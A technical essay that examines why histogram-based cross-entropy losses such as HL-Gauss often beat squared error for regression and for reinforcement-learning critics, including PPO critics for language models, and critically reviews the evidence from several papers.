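Much of the interest in these losses comes from reinforcement learning, where a critic predicts the total future reward, or return. The label is usually the reward just received plus the critic's own prediction for the next state, as in the mountain-car test of functional risk minimisation (FRM). HL-Gauss still starts from this single number, then spreads it over nearby bins.

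Distributional reinforcement learning goes further and aims to learn how the return itself varies. The best-known method, C51 (Bellemare et al., 2017), forms its target by taking the whole histogram predicted for the next state, shrinking it by the discount factor and shifting it by the reward.

Suppose the next state leads to a return of 0 or 10 with equal probability, with no reward in between and no discounting. The ordinary label is the mean, 5. HL-Gauss trains the critic towards a bump around 5, a return that never occurs, while C51 trains it towards half the probability at 0 and half at 10. Both histograms have a mean of 5, so an agent that uses only the mean would act the same way with either. Both methods also use the same kind of output layer and a cross-entropy loss, so if C51 outperforms squared error, that doesn't show whether the gain came from learning the distribution of returns.

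### A bound on the gradient

Imani and White's explanation was that the histogram loss is easier to optimise. Let $\phi$ be the activations of the last hidden layer, and let $l$ be an upper limit on how fast any bin's score changes with the parameters of the earlier layers. They proved that the gradient of the loss for one example has a norm of at most

$$(l+\|\phi\|)\sum_i|c_i-h_i|.$$

For half the squared error, the corresponding bound is $(l+\|\phi\|)\,|f(x)-y|$. The sum in the first bound is at most 2, since the $c_i$ and the $h_i$ each add up to 1, while the error in the second has no such limit. Imani and White connect this difference to a theorem by Hardt and colleagues, under which stochastic gradient descent generalises better when gradients are small and training is short.

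The bound is weaker support than it seems, because the comparison depends on the scale of the labels. In the housing example the sum is 0.57 and the error is €30,000, but if the labels are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the error becomes 0.06 and squared error has the smaller bound. Dividing any loss by ten also makes its gradients ten times smaller, but this doesn't make the problem easier, because a learning rate ten times higher undoes the change. How much the gradient varies during training could still matter. A single badly wrong example can dominate a step under squared error, while the histogram loss limits its influence.

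### Testing the rival explanations

Imani and colleagues tested this account against several others on four regression data sets. The main one, CT Position, asks for the location of a CT image along a patient's body, given 385 features. These are the test errors for networks that differ only in the output layer and the loss:

| Training | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
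| Squared error | 0.176 | 0.267 |
| Squared error, noise added to labels | 0.152 | 0.311 |
| Squared error, large gradients clipped | 0.148 | 0.231 |
| Absolute error | 0.162 | 0.389 |
| Likelihood of a mixture of Gaussians | 0.153 | 0.308 |
| Squared error on the mean of a histogram | 0.122 | 0.302 |
| One-hot histogram loss | 0.335 | 0.660 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.098 | 0.274 |

Neither learning a distribution nor robustness to outliers is enough by itself. The mixture of Gaussians also learns a distribution but did little better than squared error, and absolute error is robust to outliers but did worse than HL-Gauss. The one-hot target's poor result is mostly rounding error, since a two-hot target with the same bins had a mean absolute error of 0.103. HL-Gauss was still slightly better than the two-hot target on all four data sets.

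In this table, HL-Gauss has an advantage only in mean absolute error. Its root mean squared error was no better than that of plain squared error, and clipping the gradients gave the lowest value, although the HL-Gauss figure varied a lot between runs. The model in the sixth row keeps the histogram output but trains its mean with ordinary squared error, and it achieved about two thirds of the improvement in mean absolute error. Much of the benefit on this data set may therefore come from the softmax output layer rather than the loss. On the other three data sets, however, Imani and colleagues found that a related softmax baseline with squared error fell further behind HL-Gauss.

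A popular explanation for distributional losses is that predicting a whole distribution is a harder task that forces the network to learn better features. To test it, Imani and colleagues exchanged features between the two kinds of network and measured the mean absolute error again:

| | Own features | Other network's, as a starting point | Other network's, frozen | Random, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
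| Squared error | 0.176 | 0.185 | 2.537 | 9.305 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.187 | 2.727 |

Features from the HL-Gauss network did not help the squared-error network, even as a starting point. Predicting the histogram as a second task alongside squared error didn't help either, nor did training the network to predict higher powers of the label. These results are strong evidence against the explanation that HL-Gauss does better because it learns better features.

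The frozen columns are weaker evidence for easier optimisation, though. With frozen features, training the last layer is a convex problem under both losses, so neither should get stuck in a poor local minimum. But a squared-error network can only output a weighted sum of its features, while the mean of a softmax histogram is a nonlinear function of them. With one feature and two bins centred at 0 and 1, for example, the mean is an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. This flexibility probably explains more of the gap between 9.305 and 2.727 than well-behaved gradients do.

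Better evidence comes from watching full networks train. HL-Gauss reduced the training error much faster than squared error did, and its gradients were steadier, even after Imani and colleagues corrected for the scale of each loss. They also trained networks to fit $\sin(\alpha x)+\beta$ at 500 points, and tried learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1 for each loss. HL-Gauss was clearly faster for rapidly oscillating curves. Raising the offset $\beta$ from 0 to 10 slowed training with squared error and had no effect on HL-Gauss. The labels in this experiment have no noise at all, so there was no distribution to learn about and extra information can't have been the cause. (Subtracting the average label would be a simpler cure for the offset.)

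Overfitting doesn't seem to be involved. When Imani and colleagues varied the number of bins or the width of the Gaussian, training and test errors mostly rose and fell together. Results hardly changed with more than 30 bins, or with Gaussians between half a bin and four bins wide. Imani and colleagues describe their evidence on optimisation as preliminary, and it doesn't establish how much of the gain comes from the output layer.

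### Where the loss doesn't help

If the benefit is easier optimisation, it should disappear when squared error is already easy to optimise. Forecasts of the oil temperature in electricity transformers agree with this. Imani and colleagues compared the losses on four versions of the data with four architectures. Here are the mean squared errors for two of those versions:

| Architecture | Hourly data, first transformer: squared error | HL-Gauss | 15-minute data, first transformer: squared error | HL-Gauss |
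|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.071 | 0.383 | 0.034 | 0.324 |
| LSTM | 0.775 | 0.658 | 0.319 | 0.244 |
| GRU | 0.541 | 0.673 | 0.399 | 0.247 |
| Transformer | 0.533 | 0.639 | 0.243 | 0.259 |

LSTMs and GRUs, which are recurrent networks that process a sequence one step at a time and can be hard to train, benefited from HL-Gauss in most of the comparisons. The linear model did far worse with HL-Gauss on all four versions, and the transformer usually did about as well with either loss. The linear model with squared error was the most accurate option in every case, so a user would have gained more from choosing the right architecture than from changing the loss.

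Learning a variance doesn't always help either, as Jordahn and colleagues found for one of the molecular energies.

### Scaling up value networks

The loss became prominent through reinforcement learning, where large critics had been difficult to train. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) replaced squared error with HL-Gauss in several existing systems. Performance rose by 30% on Atari games with a mixture-of-experts network (which sends each input through only some of its parts), by 67% on robotic manipulation and by 40% on Wordle. When one large network learned many Atari games together, performance rose to 1.8 to 2.1 times its former level. Performance in chess without search improved by 70%, measured by the gap to the engine Stockfish.

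A critic's labels contain its own predictions, which doesn't happen in ordinary regression, so the labels are noisy and keep changing during training. In their preprint, Farebrother and colleagues attribute the gains primarily to how cross-entropy handles these problems. In the published abstract, they claim only that cross-entropy mitigates them. The more careful claim seems right, because the network in the chess experiment learned from Stockfish's evaluations, which don't change as the network improves, so moving labels can't be the whole reason for the gains.

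Imani and colleagues ran a similar test on Atari. They trained networks to predict the returns of fixed, already trained agents, so the results weren't complicated by an agent changing as it learned. HL-Gauss had lower errors on most of the 55 games. The evidence was very strong for absolute error ($p<0.00001$) and moderate for squared error ($p\approx0.03$), the same pattern as on the CT images.

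### Separating the loss from the rest of the recipe

Later systems combine a cross-entropy critic with other changes, so it is easy to give the loss too much credit. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) trained critics with up to a billion parameters on many simulated control tasks at once. Their method has three main components: a much larger critic with normalisation layers, a cross-entropy loss, and a learned vector that identifies each task. They use a C51-type loss, which models the distribution of returns, rather than HL-Gauss.

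To measure each component's contribution, they trained every combination of the three on nine humanoid tasks. Removing any one of them lowered performance. They then computed Shapley values, which average the improvement from adding a component over every order in which the components could be added. The larger critic accounted for about 60% of the total gain, and the loss and the task vectors together accounted for the remaining 40%. The loss's share includes any effect of reward scaling, because the runs that switched to cross-entropy also rescaled each task's rewards by the largest return seen so far.

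A separate comparison used the rescaling with both losses, and cross-entropy still worked better, particularly when one network had to learn all nine tasks. A plausible reason is that cross-entropy keeps the gradients from different tasks better balanced. If one task has returns around 1,000 and another around 10, predictions that are 10% off have errors of 100 and 1, so under squared error the first task's gradient is about a hundred times larger. Rescaling removes the average difference between tasks but not the temporary ones, while cross-entropy limits how much any example can contribute to the gradient. This argument would apply equally well to HL-Gauss.

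### Critics for language models

*Start Classifying* (2026) tests the loss in a setting where the critic can be checked directly. A language model learns mathematics by writing answers, and it receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, uses a critic that reads an unfinished answer and predicts its chance of success. The reward minus this prediction, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages what the model wrote. If the critic predicts 0.6, a correct answer has an advantage of 0.4 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.6.

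The experiment changed only the critic's output layer and loss. The HL-Gauss critic predicted a histogram with 101 bins between −0.1 and 1.1, and PPO received only its mean. The results are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over five sets of competition problems. Average accuracy is measured over 256 attempts at each problem, and pass@256 is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt.

| Critic | Outputs | Average accuracy (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
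|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 15.88 | 38.48 |
| Two-bin classifier | 2 | 15.50 | 45.67 |
| One-hot | 101 | 14.86 | 43.55 |
| Two-hot | 101 | 17.55 | 45.00 |
| HL-Gauss | 101 | 18.74 | 48.06 |

A larger output layer is not enough to match HL-Gauss. The one-hot critic also has 101 outputs, but its average accuracy was lower than the squared-error critic's. Classification alone isn't enough to raise average accuracy either, since the two-bin critic, which only classifies unfinished answers as likely to succeed or fail, didn't do so. However, every classifying critic improved pass@256 by at least 5 points.

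The controls are less decisive than they look, because the one-hot and two-hot targets are almost the same. The labels are only 0 and 1, and with these bins the two-hot target for either label puts about 92% of the probability in the bin that the one-hot target uses and the other 8% in an adjacent bin. Yet average accuracy differs by 2.69 points between them, nearly as much as the 2.86 points between squared error and HL-Gauss. *Start Classifying* reports no repeat runs or error bars, so some of these differences may be chance.

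The width of the Gaussian also mattered more than in the regression experiments. Average accuracy was 18.74% with a standard deviation of 0.75 bins, 17.00% with one bin and 16.48% with two. At two bins, the width Imani and colleagues recommend, the gain over squared error was only 0.60 points.

Results on other tasks make chance a less likely explanation for the main gain. With a different model, Qwen3-4B-Base, HL-Gauss raised average accuracy from 15.33% to 17.18% and improved on squared error in all five sets of problems. Accuracy also rose from 44.91% to 47.13% on questions the model answers using a search engine, with gains on all seven data sets, and from 37.45% to 39.15% on mathematics with a code interpreter.

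### What the better critic learned

Extra information can't explain these gains. The mean of a reward that is always 0 or 1 is the chance of success, which fully determines the distribution. The critic's labels are complete returns, so HL-Gauss does learn a slightly blurred distribution of returns, but that distribution contains no information beyond the mean.

The critics did differ in accuracy. The researchers tested them on unfinished answers to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and estimated each answer's true chance of success from 256 continuations. The HL-Gauss critic's Brier score, the mean squared error of its predicted probabilities, was about 19% lower than the squared-error critic's. The difference was largest for answers that would probably fail, where HL-Gauss scored 0.121 and the squared-error critic scored 0.296.

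The other critic was trained to minimise mean squared error, so with enough data and perfect optimisation it should have won or tied on that measure. Its failure to do so suggests a problem with training, not with the aim of predicting a mean. This is consistent with the sine experiment.

*Start Classifying* also emphasises that the HL-Gauss critic gave more symmetrical advantages. On AIME 2024 they averaged 0.458 for correct answers and −0.466 for wrong ones, against 0.227 and −0.597 with squared error. But symmetry alone doesn't show that a critic is accurate. A perfect critic's advantages average zero over all answers, so if three quarters of the answers were correct, the average for wrong answers should be three times as large in magnitude as the average for correct ones.

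From the same figures, the squared-error critic's average prediction works out at 0.77 for correct answers and 0.60 for wrong ones, compared with 0.54 and 0.47 for HL-Gauss. The HL-Gauss critic was less overconfident, but its averages for the two groups were closer together. *Start Classifying* acknowledges that the analysis doesn't prove that better-balanced advantages caused the improvement in the language model.

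### When modelling returns makes things worse

If information about the distribution of returns were valuable, more of it should help. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar, 2026) tested this with a flow-matching critic, which starts with a random number and moves it towards the predicted value in several small steps. A network computes the direction of each step, and training gives it a target at every point along the path.

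Such a critic can learn the distribution of returns, if different random starting points lead to different possible returns. It can also learn only the expected return, if training sends every starting point to the same value. Agrawalla and colleagues trained both versions with the same architecture and settings on four simulated tasks:

| Task | Success with expected return (%) | Success with return distribution (%) |
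|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a large maze | 52 | 30 |
| Four-legged robot in a giant maze | 86 | 74 |
| Robot arm moving two cubes | 72 | 72 |
| Humanoid in a medium maze | 94 | 94 |

Modelling the distribution made no difference on two tasks and worsened results on the other two. The two versions' average predictions were similar, but the distributional version's outputs varied much more between starting points, so it had learned something about the spread of returns without performing better.

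This doesn't contradict the results for HL-Gauss, which also uses a single expected value as its label. It is harder to reconcile with the success of C51-type critics, including the one in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, unless those critics benefit mainly from cross-entropy and bounded gradients. Four tasks are too few to settle the question for all distributional methods. These tasks also don't reward knowing the spread of returns, which an agent that has to avoid rare disasters could use.

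The flow-matching critic learns by squared error on the direction of each step, so cross-entropy isn't the only way to get a better critic. Agrawalla and colleagues attribute its success to the many targets along the path, which let later steps correct earlier ones and help the network adapt to changing labels. When they froze all but the last two layers halfway through training, ordinary critics collapsed, while flow-matching critics continued to improve. Flow-matching critics also tolerated more label noise. The explanations for flow matching and cross-entropy both concern fitting noisy, moving labels with gradient descent, and neither requires the distribution to be informative.

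### The cost of choosing a range

Unlike squared error, a histogram needs a lowest and a highest value set before training. If this range is too narrow, it cuts off part of the Gaussian and biases the target. In the housing example, a house that sold for €500,000 is at the upper end of the range, so half its Gaussian falls outside, and the rescaled target has a mean of about €431,000. Imani and colleagues therefore recommend extending the range by three standard deviations on each side. The range for the language-model critics was −0.1 to 1.1 instead of 0 to 1 for the same reason.

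If the range is too wide, the bins become coarse. With 128 bins between −100 and 100, each bin is about 1.6 wide, so returns between 0 and 10 occupy only six or seven of them. For some quantities, no range works well. Imani and colleagues give the example of views of online videos, where including a few viral hits would make the bins so wide that the histogram could hardly distinguish ordinary videos.

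Reinforcement learning makes the choice harder because returns grow as the agent improves. Chang, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, propose learning the two ends of the range, $\nu_{\min}$ and $\nu_{\max}$, together with the critic. Their objective is

$$\alpha\max(|\nu_{\min}|,|\nu_{\max}|)+\frac1\alpha\,\text{cross-entropy}+\lambda\left((1-Z)-\epsilon\right),$$

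where $Z$ is the share of the Gaussian inside the range. The first term keeps the range small. The last one pushes it outwards when more than a small share $\epsilon$ of the Gaussian falls outside, since training raises $\lambda$ for as long as that happens.

Without the first term, the range grew without limit, because wide enough bins put every label in the same bin. The cross-entropy is then zero even though the critic has learned nothing. The histogram loss can be compared between two models only if they use the same bins.

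Chang and colleagues justify the small range with a theorem from Imani and colleagues. If $a$ and $b$ are the ends of the range, the squared difference between the means of target and prediction is at most

$$4\max(|a|,|b|)^2\,\min\left(\tfrac12D_{\mathrm{KL}},\ 1-e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}}\right),$$

so a smaller range gives a tighter guarantee. The guarantee is very loose, however. For the network in the five-bin example it allows a difference of about €310,000 between the two means, when the actual difference is about €30,000. It's a reason to try shorter ranges, but it can't show that they improve predictions.

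In experiments on 11 simulated control tasks with ten runs each, the learned range performed about as well as a fixed range of −100 to 100 on most tasks, and clearly better on some of the humanoid ones. On two tasks, neither histogram method clearly beat a critic trained with squared error. Chang and colleagues also tried fixing the range from the start at its final learned value. This helped on one humanoid task but did less well on tasks where the best range kept growing. The method still needs some tuning, because the best value of $\alpha$ depends on the task.

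### A better loss within empirical risk minimisation

Training with HL-Gauss still averages a loss on the network's outputs over the examples, so it is empirical risk minimisation (ERM) with a different loss. A critic's labels change during training, so there is no fixed empirical risk to minimise, but this is also true with squared error.

Unlike the FRM loss, a histogram loss doesn't measure how correcting one prediction would change the others. The success of histogram losses is therefore evidence against squared error as the default for large networks, but it doesn't particularly support function-space losses. It shows that changing only the output loss within ERM can matter a great deal.

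It also raises the standard FRM has to meet. Histogram critics have worked well on temporal-difference labels, so one would be a natural baseline for FRM in the mountain-car experiment. It would also need much less computation, because there is no curvature matrix to invert. For the 7-billion-parameter language model, the histogram's extra outputs made up less than 0.01% of the parameters and left the training speed almost unchanged.
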